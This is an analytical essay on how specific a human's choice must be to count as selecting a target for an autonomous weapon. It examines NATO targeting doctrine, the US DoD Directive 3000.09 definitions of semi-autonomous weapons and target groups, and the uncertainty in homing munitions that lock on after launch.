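# How specific a human's target choice must be to count as human selection of the target

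## What selecting a target involves

Most definitions describe an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that can select and engage targets without human intervention. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the United States Congress, reported in March 2026 that international forums still had no agreed definition of these weapons. Part of the difficulty is that it is unclear what a human has to do to count as having "selected" the target.

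Suppose a commander orders an attack on enemy tanks in a valley. Her crew launches a missile that scans the ground with a sensor, uses software to recognise a tank, and dives on it. There is a fair case that the commander selected that tank, because she chose to attack tanks and the missile hit one. Yet she never knew of this particular tank, and another one a kilometre up the valley would have satisfied her order just as well. The United States used a missile of roughly this kind as an example in *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The American delegation asked whether worries about these weapons concern the type of weapon or the way people use it. This is a good question because people can use the same missile under very different orders.

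In the United States, the answer helps determine which weapons need special approval. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires senior officials to review many weapons that select their own targets, both before development and before fielding. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that officials can waive this requirement. The answer also affects what a treaty would cover, because the GGE's draft of June 2026 excludes a system when the people behind the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. It also affects who must check the target, since the law of armed conflict gives that duty to those who plan or decide upon an attack, and a commander cannot check a tank before anyone has found it.

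### Selection and engagement

"Engage" is easier to define than "select". To engage a target is to use force against it. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) reviewed the record of the Geneva talks and found no participant who had proposed a different meaning for "engage". To select a target is to decide that a particular person, object or group is the thing to attack.

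Selecting a target and engaging it can be done separately. A bomb that flies to coordinates a crew entered before release engages the target but does not select it. If the target was a tank that has since left, the bomb hits empty ground. Software that flags a vehicle in drone video and recommends a strike helps select the target but does not engage it. Sari classes that software as decision support because at least one human decision stands between its output and any use of force. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets with no human in between.

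Selecting a target also requires alternatives. Sari starts from the everyday sense of "selecting", in which someone applies criteria to several candidates, picks some and sets the others aside. On Sari's account, a landmine reacts to a victim without selecting one, because it explodes when anything sets it off and typically doesn't compare candidates.

People disagree about how much of the work before a strike counts as selecting a target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) included searching, detecting, identifying and tracking in a 2015 definition that Sari cites. A narrower reading includes only the commitment to attack one object rather than others. In the valley, nearly everything the missile did after launch was selection on the wide reading, while only the moment when it settled on one tank was selection on the narrow one. The missile did some selecting on either reading.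 It is still an open question whether the commander's earlier choice of "tanks" was also selection and, if so, whether it was enough to count as human selection of the target.

### How a force narrows down its targets

Armed forces select targets in stages. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) sets out a cycle of six phases. Sari reads the cycle as a progressive narrowing, in which staff start with many possible targets and apply one set of criteria after another until a few are approved for attack.

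The cycle begins with guidance. The North Atlantic Council, which represents NATO's member states, approves "target sets", broad groups of things that work together for a military purpose. One set might be the enemy's armoured forces, but nobody is considering individual tanks at this stage. The force commander adds objectives and limits, including guidance on what belongs on a no-strike list.

The next step is target development, in which intelligence staff find things of interest and establish what each one is, where it is, what it does and why it matters. Our tank now has its own file and a place on a list of candidates. Other staff check whether the intelligence in the file is accurate. A validation board, chaired by the force commander and attended by legal advisers, then considers whether attacking the tank would serve the objectives and comply with the law. If the tank passes, it goes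 on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are conditions on, for example, when it may be attacked.

Planners work out which weapons would suit each candidate target and what harm they might do to civilians nearby. The commander ranks the candidates and gives final approval. The result is the joint prioritised target list, which in NATO's system is a formal order to the air, land and other component commands to engage the targets on it.

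One filter remains. Before the strike, whoever carries it out must make a positive identification, by eye, by radar signature or by some other means. NATO splits this into function and location, that is, what the thing is and where it is, and asks for "reasonable certainty" that it is a valid military objective. Until this moment everyone has been working on a file. Positive identification ties the file to a piece of metal in a field. (The sixth phase, assessment, measures what the attack achieved.)

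Most tanks move before this cycle is finished. For targets that appear too late for it, NATO has a faster procedure, dynamic targeting, in which the force finds the object, fixes its position, tracks it, decides, and engages. Staff apply the same kinds of criteria more quickly, often within one small team. The doctrine excludes close combat, so a tank crew firing at the tank in front of it goes through none of these boards and lists. The full cycle is the most elaborate form of selection, but it is still a useful model because it separates steps that a gunner performs together in two seconds.

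On this model, humans start making choices well before anyone has seen the tank. When they approve armoured forces as a target set, they are already choosing to pursue some things and leave others alone. Sari concludes that humans do part of the selecting even with a weapon that everyone would call autonomous. Because humans always take part in selection, their involvement alone doesn't distinguish one weapon from another. To distinguish them, one has to ask which steps the human took, and in particular whether a human took the step from "tanks" to this tank.

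Machines already do some of the steps. Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme, uses computer vision to detect, classify and track objects in drone video and satellite images, which are tasks from the start of the cycle. Israel's Habsora system reportedly cross-checks telephone, image and location data before presenting a possible target to an analyst. Checking the quality of intelligence has proved harder to automate because it involves judging whether a source is credible. Sari found automated tools at every stage but no system that runs the whole sequence.

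A weapon in flight has less computing power and less data than a headquarters. Sari therefore expects it to take over only steps near the end of the targeting cycle: its sensor detects something, its software compares that with a stored profile, and a match serves as approval to strike. People most often cite the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made attack drone, as a weapon that goes further. A United Nations panel described its use in Libya in March 2020 as a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari replies that even if the panel's description is accurate, finding a target is only part of the cycle, and nothing in the account shows that the drone developed and validated targets on board.

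The roles can also be reversed, with software proposing the tank and a human making the positive identification at the end. That human may study the picture and refuse, or may have no role beyond pressing "confirm". A person's involvement somewhere in the sequence therefore does little to show whether a human selected the target.

### Five instructions

How much of the target selection is left to the missile depends on the commander's order. Suppose the commander can launch the same missiles under any of these five orders.

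1. Attack this tank, which a drone is tracking now. The commander has fixed one object, and somebody has already judged it to be an enemy tank. The missile must steer to it and choose a point of impact. If smoke hides the tank for ten seconds, the machine must also settle whether the tank that comes out is the one that went in. That can go wrong, but it is a matter of recognising a known object, and the missile does not choose among candidates.

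2. Attack these six tanks, each of which is on a list. Staff have cleared six objects one by one. The machine may still have to decide which missile goes to which tank, and in what order. If there are only four missiles, it must pick one of fifteen possible sets of four tanks, and two tanks will survive because of how it picked. It must also match each entry on the list to something on the ground, and the tanks may have moved since.

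3. Attack that column of tanks on that road. The commander has fixed a group that she has seen or knows of from a report, without going through its members. The machine must work out where the column begins and ends, which is not trivial if a lorry is following the last tank at fifty metres. Then it must choose which of the tanks to hit.

4. Attack any tank of a given type in this box, 5 km by 5 km, in the next 30 minutes. The commander has fixed a type, 25 square kilometres of ground and half an hour. The machine must search, decide whether anything it finds is a tank of that type, and choose among those it finds. The box might hold forty such tanks or none, and the commander need not know which.

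5. Attack any military vehicle in the box. The commander has fixed the ground and a very loose description. The machine has the same searching and choosing to do, and must now tell military vehicles from civilian ones as well. These do not always look different: an army and a building firm may drive the same model of lorry. An army ambulance is a military vehicle too, and the law protects it from attack.

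Instructions 1, 2 and 3 refer to particular objects that somebody on the commander's side has already picked out, individually or as a group. Instructions 4 and 5 give a description, and anything that meets it becomes a target, including a tank that nobody on her side knew about.

Suppose that under instruction 1 the tank drives off behind a barn and an identical enemy tank takes its place. If the missile hits the second tank, it has hit the wrong one, even though the second tank may be a lawful target. Under instruction 4 the same strike would not be a mistake, because the order didn't single out a particular tank. A strike under that instruction would be a mistake only if the missile hit something other than the specified type of tank, such as a tractor, or struck outside the box or the half hour. Sari puts the start of autonomous target selection in about the same place. A system that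 attacks one preselected target doesn't choose between candidates, whereas a system that searches for members of a category selects a target when it finds one.

The number of objects an order covers is a poor guide to whether it selects a particular target or only describes one. "Any tank in the yard behind the mill between 14:00 and 14:05" may fit exactly one tank, but it is still a description, because if the tank the commander had in mind left at noon and another has parked there since, her order covers the second tank. A commander can also select one particular column that contains sixty vehicles.

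The box in instruction 4 only limits where the missile may search, so choosing the box does not count as selecting the target. NATO does count an area as a possible target (the United States, in a reservation to the doctrine, prefers a narrower definition), and a commander can order artillery to shell a patch of ground. But in instruction 4 the commander does not order an attack on 25 square kilometres of countryside.

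The column fits least well. The order specifies a particular group, since a missile that attacked a column on the next road would be attacking the wrong one. But if one tank in the column replaced another before the missile arrived, the order would still cover it, much as under instruction 4. The United States' *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), another statement to the GGE, distinguishes uses in which the operator "has not expressly intended to strike a specific target or group of targets" when activating the weapon. The words "or group" put the column in the same category as the single tank, even though the commander who orders the attack does not know which tank in the column the missile will hit.

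## The United States rule on operator-selected targets

United States policy also puts the column in the same category as the single tank. The rule is in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which was replaced in January 2023 by a new version with the same title (2023). The 2023 version applies to the armed services and the rest of the Department, and it covers guided munitions as well as armed drones and vehicles. It does not cover mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

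### How the directive sorts weapons

Under the 2023 text, a weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning they are designed so that an operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Suppose a missile finds a tank, shows the tank to an operator, and strikes unless the operator cancels within ten seconds. The missile is still an autonomous weapon because it can strike without further action from the operator, so United States policy does not count the chance to veto a target as selecting it.

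The United States rule defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A missile that shows the crew a tank and waits for someone to approve the strike meets this definition.

The Department defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. Read literally, this means the crew must select the target, and a choice by the commander, or by the board that approved a target list, would not be enough. That reading is probably too literal, since the directive elsewhere refers to the intentions of commanders and operators together. But the directive has no separate rule for targets that a headquarters selects and a crew receives.

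The definition of a "specific target group" matters most for the five instructions. The Department of Defense defines it as "a discrete group of potential targets", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. The definition excludes general classes and specific types of target, so neither "tanks" nor one model of tank counts as a group.

Instructions 1 and 2 clearly meet the definition, because someone has selected each tank individually. The column in instruction 3 is close to the Department's own example of a formation, although the directive leaves open how tightly bounded a group must be. Instruction 4 names a type of tank, which the definition excludes in almost the same words. The box and the half hour make no difference, because there is no exception for a type of target within a small area. Instruction 5 is broader still. If the Department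 intends crews to use the missile under instruction 4 or 5, the missile is an autonomous weapon.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The 2012 directive used the phrase "specific target groups" without defining it. Someone who wanted to avoid extra review could have argued that "tanks of this model in this valley" was a specific group, because it specifies both the model and the place. The 2023 definition makes that argument very hard to defend.

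The Department also reworded its definition of target selection. In 2012 it was the "determination" that a target, or a specific group of them, "is to be engaged". In 2023 it became "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". A determination is a decision, but identification may mean either deciding on a target or recognising what something is. The directive lets semi-autonomous weapons do the second, because it permits them to perform functions that include "identifying potential targets". It therefore uses the same word for a function the weapon may perform and for target selection, which only the operator may do.

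Identifying a target "for engagement" probably means deciding that this particular target is the one to hit. Software that only labels an object as a tank has identified a potential target but has not made that decision. On that reading, the rule is the same as before, but the 2012 wording was clearer. Neither document explains why the wording changed.

The two texts differ in other ways that affect who selects the target, or who checks a weapon that selects its own.

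| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects | A "human operator" | An "operator", whom the glossary defines as a person |
| Limits on an engagement | A time frame that fits the intentions of commanders and operators | A time frame and a geographic area, plus other relevant constraints |
| Weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes | No express rule | Senior review, unless another exemption applies |
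| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Defence of crewed bases and platforms, but never selecting humans as targets | Materiel targets only; also networked defence, and defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms that lose communications | Must not select new targets | No corresponding rule |
| Waiver of senior review in urgent cases | Could not cover the legal review | The waiver clause no longer makes that exception |

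Dropping "human" before "operator" changes little, because the glossary defines an operator as a person. The new geographic limit is more notable. The Department treats limits on where a weapon may engage targets as a safeguard for every weapon under the directive, but not as a substitute for selecting the target. If it did, instruction 4 would count as semi-autonomous.

### What the machine may do

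Under the Department of Defense's definition, a semi-autonomous weapon may perform many functions itself, provided the operator keeps control over the decision to select individual targets and specific target groups. These functions include, but are not limited to, acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, cueing them to operators (pointing them out), prioritising selected targets, timing the shot, and homing in on selected targets. The category also includes, under separate conditions, some homing munitions that find their target after launch.

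The list uses "potential targets" for finding, tracking, identifying and cueing, which come before the operator's choice, and "selected targets" for prioritising and homing, which come after it. A machine may therefore decide which of six selected tanks to hit first. The directive does not mention software that ranks forty candidates before anyone has selected one, but the list does not rule it out, provided that the operator still makes the choice.

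Suppose software searches a valley, finds forty vehicles, labels eleven of them as tanks and shows one of the tanks to the crew. A crew member looks at it and orders the strike. The weapon then times its own firing and steers itself to the target. Under the United States rule, the weapon is still semi-autonomous, even though the human only approved one tank.

The directive is much stricter about who makes that decision than about how well they make it. It sets no minimum time for looking at the picture and no number of alternatives that the operator must see. It requires an interface that helps operators make "informed and appropriate decisions", and in 2023 the Department added that the interface should, for instance, show clearly which actions are the operator's and which are the system's. Both kinds of weapon must also allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".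 Xiaodon Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. Noah Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026) cites a 2016 American statement that the vagueness is deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the setting.

Having control of a decision is different from exercising judgment in it. A crew member who approves every tank that appears on the screen without looking has formally kept control of the decision. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon doesn't cover whether she has exercised an appropriate level of judgment.

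### Which weapons go to senior review

The semi-autonomous label matters mostly because it exempts a weapon from senior review. Three officials conduct that review before formal development: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In the review before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

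The 2023 directive includes a flow chart of questions for deciding whether a weapon needs this review. If the answer to any of them is yes, the weapon goes through ordinary acquisition procedures instead.

1. Does an earlier senior approval already cover the weapon, or will people use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends platforms or installations with people on them, firing only at materiel? The attack must be time-critical, or a saturation attack, in which many weapons arrive at once.
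3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels, again firing only at materiel?
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel? The 2012 text gives some forms of electronic attack as an example.

Weapons in the last three groups may select their own targets, so an exemption from senior review does not show that a human selected the target. For example, a gun that picks out incoming missiles and shoots them down to protect a ship is an autonomous weapon. It is exempt because it is defensive, fires at objects and has an operator who can stop it.

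For weapons that do need review, the officials must examine target selection directly. Before development, they must verify that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area that commanders and operators intend, and that it will stop or ask for more input if it cannot. In 2023 the Department of Defense added another check on whether the weapon's design and planned use, including its "target selection and engagement logic", account for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

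The officials must review the weapon again if the military later changes its algorithms, missions, environments or intended targets so much that it falls outside what they approved. If they had approved the missile for instruction 4, against one type of tank, using it under instruction 5 against any military vehicle would probably require a new review.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, but they still need realistic testing, operator training and a legal review. The 2023 directive also calls for officials to document their reasons for placing a weapon in an exempt category, once before formal development and again before fielding. This is a useful safeguard, since a programme can avoid the senior review by calling its weapon semi-autonomous. However, the directive does not require the Department to publish the document.

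### When communications fail

An operator can select a target only while she can communicate with the weapon. A 2012 Department of Defense rule therefore required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not select and engage any target or target group that an authorised human operator had not already selected.

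Suppose an operator selects a tank for an armed drone to attack, and jamming then cuts the link. The 2012 rule allowed the drone to attack that tank, but not to look for another one if the tank had gone. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (an expendable armed drone that can circle before it attacks), fit what the rule allowed. According to Tan's article in Just Security, they could pursue a selected target after losing the data link, while operators piloted most of the flight before the final dive.

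The 2023 text does not contain this rule, but its definitions still have most of the same effect. If designers intend a drone to start selecting targets when it loses contact, the drone has an autonomous mode and needs senior review unless another exemption applies.

The general duties in the 2023 directive do not fully replace the specific duty in the 2012 version. For example, a drone might not be intended to select targets on its own but have software that would let it do so if its communications link failed. The 2012 version specifically required designers to prevent this. The 2023 version requires them only to meet general duties, such as minimising the probability and consequences of failures that lead to unintended engagements. It lists "communications degradation" as a possible cause of failure, so designers must still consider the problem, but it no longer spells out what the drone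 must not do.

This is a practical concern because jamming gives militaries a reason to build drones that can work without a communications link. Tan cites Ukrainian intelligence on the V2U, a Russian loitering munition from 2025 that can operate without radio control and reportedly uses its own sensors and software to select and engage targets.

### "Intended to only engage"

The directive defines an autonomous weapon by its capabilities but a semi-autonomous weapon by its intended use. A weapon that can select its own targets, but which the military intends to use only against targets that operators have selected, seems to fit both definitions.

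In 2023 the Department of Defense partly resolved this by exempting a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A missile with two settings, one for a selected tank and one for any tank in a defined area, therefore needs review even if crews almost always use the first. But a capability that nobody intends to use does not by itself trigger review, so identical hardware can be classified differently depending on its intended use.

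The Altius 600 and 700, drones from the American company Anduril, may be a real example. According to Tan in Just Security, they can recognise and track targets by themselves and coordinate attacks as a swarm when they run on the company's Lattice software. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene, which would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must decide whether to engage or abort when the drone finds a potential target. That would mean the military uses it as a semi-autonomous weapon.

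Tan concludes that a weapon is autonomous partly because people choose to let it act alone, and that only doctrine and policy keep some weapons in the semi-autonomous category. The general point follows from the directive's wording. The evidence about the Altius is weaker because it comes largely from the company, which has reasons to advertise autonomy to buyers and human control to everyone else. Tan warns that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. Neither the marketing nor the interview establishes how the Pentagon classified the drone.

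A good reason to consider intended use is that a test based on ability alone would treat instructions 1 and 4 alike whenever crews used the same missile for both. It would also cover many ordinary homing missiles, because a sensor that can find the chosen tank can often find the one next to it.

An intention is harder to inspect than a machine. If only a confirmation step keeps a drone from selecting its own targets, a software update could remove that step without visibly changing the drone. A military unit that keeps losing its data links would have an obvious motive to ask for the update.

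The directive requires senior regional and functional commanders to ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions without specific approval. Removing the confirmation step from an offensive drone would normally require senior review. This is a real constraint within the chain of command, but outsiders would find it very hard to check compliance.

The label also does not show which weapons the United States has. Tan thinks that, on a natural reading of the directive, the military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. That goes further than the text, which sets out how to get such a weapon approved but neither bans them nor lists any approvals. Tan acknowledges that the Department has not directly denied deploying such weapons.

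### The revision ordered in 2026

In a June 2026 memorandum, the president ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, as part of an effort to "responsibly accelerate the use of AI" in intelligence and war. Writing in Just Security, Tan urged the Pentagon to use the update to clarify what counts as a specific target group and how the directive's categories apply to newer weapons.

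The deadline passed without the Department publishing a revised directive. The news agency IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, from 27 September 2026, reported that the revised version had not yet been released, and news searches on 4 December 2026 did not find one either. The Department may have finished a revision without announcing it, but the 2023 definitions are the latest public wording on target groups.

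Congress may also make the directive's review process a legal requirement. The Senate Armed Services Committee included this change in its draft of the 2027 defence bill, which it finished on 10 June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association. The Pentagon could not then abolish the review by issuing a new directive. The draft would also require weapons to record their "target selection data and logic". Investigators could use these records to establish whether an operator picked out a tank or merely approved a search that found it. But the committee also urges the Department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so the draft is not an attempt to keep machines out of target selection.

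In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revised version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which American forces decide what to attack, without announcing it. Bloomberg News reviewed the document, which is unclassified but not public, and NDTV published the Bloomberg report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but also that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

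A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Department's "AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". The official was describing present practice and the chapter concerns the future, so this statement need not contradict the doctrine. But it makes the doctrine poor evidence that American weapons already select targets in this way.

If a weapon initiated an attack while a human only monitored it, the directive would class it as operator-supervised and therefore autonomous. It would need senior review unless it was defending against certain kinds of attack or met another exemption. The Department of Defense expressly excluded systems that are not weapon systems from the 2023 directive, so headquarters software that proposes targets to an officer may fall outside it. The missile that attacks one of those targets would still be semi-autonomous if the officer, acting as its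 operator, kept control of the decision to select that target. How much of that decision must be the officer's own work depends on what the directive means by "appropriate levels of human judgment."

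## Homing munitions that find their target after launch

When an officer selects a tank and orders a missile strike, her choice determines what is destroyed only if the missile hits that tank. Some missiles are almost certain to hit it because they are already tracking it at launch. Others start searching only in flight, by which time the tank may have moved and something similar may be nearby. The officer has still picked out one particular object, as under instruction 1, but she depends on the missile to find it again.

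### Locking on before and after launch

A homing munition has a seeker, the sensor and software that find a target and steer the munition towards it. The seeker "locks on" when it begins to track one particular object.

With lock-on before launch, the operator sees the object directly or through a sensor, points the seeker at it, checks that the seeker is tracking it, and fires. The seeker then only has to follow that object until impact, though smoke, a decoy or a fault can break the lock. TWZ's *Infrared Seeker For APKWS Guided 70mm Rockets Unveiled* (2025) describes a new version of an American rocket that works this way. The operator shines a laser on the target to lock the infrared seeker in the rocket's nose onto it, and after firing, the rocket guides itself to the target. With the standard model, someone has to keep the laser on the target for the whole flight. In both versions, the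 operator chooses which object the rocket should hit before launch.

Lock-on after launch works in a different order.

1. The operator learns of a target, often from somebody else's radar, drone or patrol aircraft. She may never see it herself. She knows what it is believed to be, where it was a short while ago and perhaps its course and speed.

2. She, or a fire-control computer, predicts where the target will be when the missile arrives. She loads that position into the missile and fires.

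3. The missile flies towards the predicted position using inertial navigation, which estimates its location from its own accelerations and turns. Its seeker may be off for most of the flight.

4. Near the predicted position, the seeker switches on and searches. If the missile combines radar with an infrared camera, the radar may pick up several objects. Software ranks them by how well they fit the target's expected position and speed, and the camera helps to determine which of them looks most like a target.

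5. The seeker locks on to the best match and the missile attacks it.

The operator may do nothing after step 2, but which object the missile will hit is not settled until step 5, which could be ten minutes later. If only one object is in front of the seeker, the last two steps involve very little choice. If there are four, the software applies criteria to them and rejects three, which is what Sari means by "selecting".

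Armed forces accept this uncertainty so they can fire at targets beyond the horizon and so the launching ship or aircraft doesn't have to stay within sight of its target.

### The acquisition basket

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive counts "fire and forget" and lock-on-after-launch munitions as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics, techniques and procedures to "maximize the probability that the only targets within the seeker's acquisition basket" are ones an operator has selected. The acquisition basket is the space the seeker covers when it switches on, and the missile may strike anything in it.

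Under this clause, the human selects a target and then arranges the shot so that the seeker is unlikely to find anything else. A crew can do this by firing from closer in, getting a more recent position for the target, having the seeker switch on later, or approaching from a side with no other traffic. They can also hold their fire while a merchant convoy passes.

The wording leaves some gaps. Maximising a probability means making it as high as circumstances allow, which may not be very high. The clause also covers only the moment "when the seeker activates", although a second ship could sail into view a few seconds later. A sensible reading of "target" includes anything the seeker might lock on to. On a very literal reading, a fishing boat is not a target, so a basket full of fishing boats would contain no targets except the selected warship, which can hardly be what the drafters meant.

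The clause applies to a munition and the procedures for using it, so a single error does not change the munition's category. If a missile missed the selected warship and its software picked a freighter instead, the missile would still be semi-autonomous. Under the directive, sinking the freighter would be an "unintended engagement", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target.

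The United States gave the GGE a slightly different account of the same weapons in *The Autonomy Aspect of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a September 2025 paper in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. In the paragraph Sari quotes, the United States explains that an operator using lock-on after launch generally fires when she anticipates that the weapon will find and lock on to "the target that the operator intends to strike". It concludes that "it makes sense not to include" these weapons when characterising lethal autonomous weapons.

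The directive relies on procedures, whereas the paper relies on what the operator expects. Procedures are easier to check, since an inspector can read in a manual how old a position report may be before a crew has to get a new one. An expectation may be sincere but badly founded, for instance if an operator fires on an hour-old report because nobody has told her that the target left port. The two should usually go together, since following good procedures gives an operator grounds for her expectation. But a country that adopted only the paper's language would have a weaker test, unless it also required the expectation to be reasonable.

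On both accounts, human selection of the target depends on the probability that the missile will find only the ship the operator picked. Neither the directive's clause nor the passages that Sari quotes give a figure for that probability.

### An illustrative calculation

In this invented example, a crew knows exactly where an enemy warship is when they fire, and the missile takes 10 minutes to arrive. At 30 knots, the warship can travel 9.3 km in that time. It could have gone in any direction, so it may be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 9.3 km and an area of about 269 km². The seeker has to cover the whole circle to be sure of finding it.

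Suppose other ships are placed at random, with an average of one per 100 km². The crew should then expect about 2.7 of them in the circle. The chance of finding none is e⁻ᵐ, where m is the expected number, so here it is e⁻²·⁷, or about 7%. The basket therefore has about a 93% chance of containing at least one ship that nobody selected.

If the missile receives the warship's new position one minute before impact, the warship can move only 0.93 km in that time. This cuts the circle's radius to a tenth and its area to a hundredth, or 2.7 km². The expected number of other ships in the circle falls to 0.027, and the chance that there are none rises to about 97%.

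| Age of the last known position when the missile arrives | Area the warship may be in | Other ships expected there | Chance of no other ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 269 km² | 2.7 | 7% |
| 5 minutes | 67 km² | 0.67 | 51% |
| 2 minutes | 10.8 km² | 0.11 | 90% |
| 1 minute | 2.7 km² | 0.027 | 97% |

Having fewer ships in the area has the same effect as having a more recent target position. With one ship per 10,000 km², there would be a 97% chance that the basket contained no other ships, even if the crew's information was ten minutes old. So the seeker could do much more of the target selection in a busy strait than in mid-ocean, where it might do almost none, even with the same missile fired by the same crew in the same way.

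It is also possible to estimate how often the missile would hit the right ship. If the seeker cannot tell ships apart and locks on to one at random, it hits the warship about 35% of the time with a ten-minute-old position, and about 99% of the time with a one-minute-old position. (The formula is (1 − e⁻ᵐ)/m, which averages over the possible numbers of other ships.)

A better seeker would also improve the odds. Suppose the software correctly rejects nine out of ten other ships and never rejects the warship. With a ten-minute-old position, only 0.27 other ships would then remain as candidates on average. The warship would be the only candidate 76% of the time, and the missile would hit it about 88% of the time. But this improvement would come from the software choosing better among the ships in the basket, whereas a fresher position leaves fewer ships there. The directive's clause is about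 what is in the basket, so a better seeker does not obviously help a munition satisfy it.

The model is crude. Ships gather in lanes and around ports, and a warship often sails with escorts, so the other ships are not placed at random. A warship is also unlikely to reverse course at full speed, so the crew can usually predict its position better than the circle suggests. A narrower seeker would take in fewer other ships, but it might also miss the warship. If a tracking radar has confused two ships, the update will not help, because the missile will receive a very accurate position for the wrong one.

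Still, the calculation shows why the word "maximize" matters. Suppose a crew cannot update the missile after launch, and the best available procedure gives a 7% chance that the warship is alone in the basket. Read literally, the directive is satisfied, because no available procedure gives a higher probability. Yet it would be strange to say that the crew selected the ship the missile hit, when on average it could have hit nearly three others instead. A sensible reading is that the probability must be high as well as maximised, but the directive does not specify how high. Its definition of "failure" has the same gap, because it calls for designers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, but leaves those levels undefined.

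### Radars, warships and drones

An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's signals. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a speaker describes a typical shot, in which a pilot believes there is an enemy radar ahead and fires. After some distance, the missile turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. No human supervises the missile after launch.

If the pilot knows of a particular radar, this fits the directive's clause fairly well. A large radar may stay in one place for the few minutes the missile is in the air, and a seeker that responds only to certain radar signals ignores most of what is on the ground. Sari uses the American HARM missile as his example and concludes that when someone fires it at a radar they have already identified, it refines its point of impact but does not select a target.

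This could change if the radar's crew switch it off while a second radar of the same type is transmitting 5 km further on, inside the basket. The missile may then attack the second radar. If it does, the pilot selected a radar, but her selection didn't determine which one the missile hit. If she had fired without knowing of any radar, hoping one would start transmitting, she would not have selected a particular target.

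The speaker on ChinaTalk adds that the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital. This is a serious worry, but it shows that even the most specific human choice can be badly informed, not that the missile selected the target. The pilot picked out that radar and the missile hit it, but she did not know what was underneath.

Lockheed Martin's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) is harder to classify because its seeker does more. A post on Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, describes how two of the writer's colleagues disagreed about it. One called LRASM autonomous because it selects and engages a target. The other said it was not, because a human selects the targets before launch. The writer thinks both are right. LRASM can navigate in places where other weapons cannot and change course on the way. When it reaches its preselected targets, it makes a further selection among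 them. The mechanism it uses to identify targets is not public, but the writer suspects it resembles the image recognition in other precision weapons.

A missile like this might count as semi-autonomous under either of two parts of the directive. The first is the clause on homing munitions, which depends on keeping other ships out of the basket. That clause fits awkwardly with a missile that can tell ships apart, because this ability is most useful when other ships are present. The second is the general definition, which lets a weapon home in on selected targets and does not mention a basket.

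If every homing missile could qualify under the general definition alone, the special clause would be almost redundant. That is a good reason to think a munition that locks on after launch has to meet the clause's condition about the basket. But the directive introduces the clause with "This includes", so it could be read as giving one example of a semi-autonomous weapon without restricting the others. The text does not make clear which reading is correct.

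For LRASM, whether the crew selected the target depends largely on the description they give the missile. If they specify a position, course and appearance that together fit only one ship in the area, the seeker is recognising a ship that they chose. But if the description fits any destroyer of a certain class, the seeker cannot distinguish the destroyer the crew may have had in mind from a sister ship 3 km away. The identification mechanism is undisclosed, so outsiders cannot easily tell which case is closer to the truth.

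Drones that lose their communications link raise a similar problem over much shorter times. The earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 that Tan described in Just Security could keep pursuing a selected target after the data link failed. This is close to lock-on before launch because, although the drone is already flying, the operator sees the target on video and selects it before the link fails.

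Suppose the target is a tank moving at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, and the drone's camera takes 30 pictures a second. The tank moves only 33 cm between pictures, so the tracking software can look for the same shape in almost the same place. As long as the pictures keep coming, the operator's choice effectively settles what the drone will hit. But during the ten seconds of smoke imagined under instruction 1, the tank could move up to 100 metres and come out next to another one. The drone then has to search for its lost target, much as a lock-on-after-launch missile does, and with no link, the operator cannot tell it which tank she chose.

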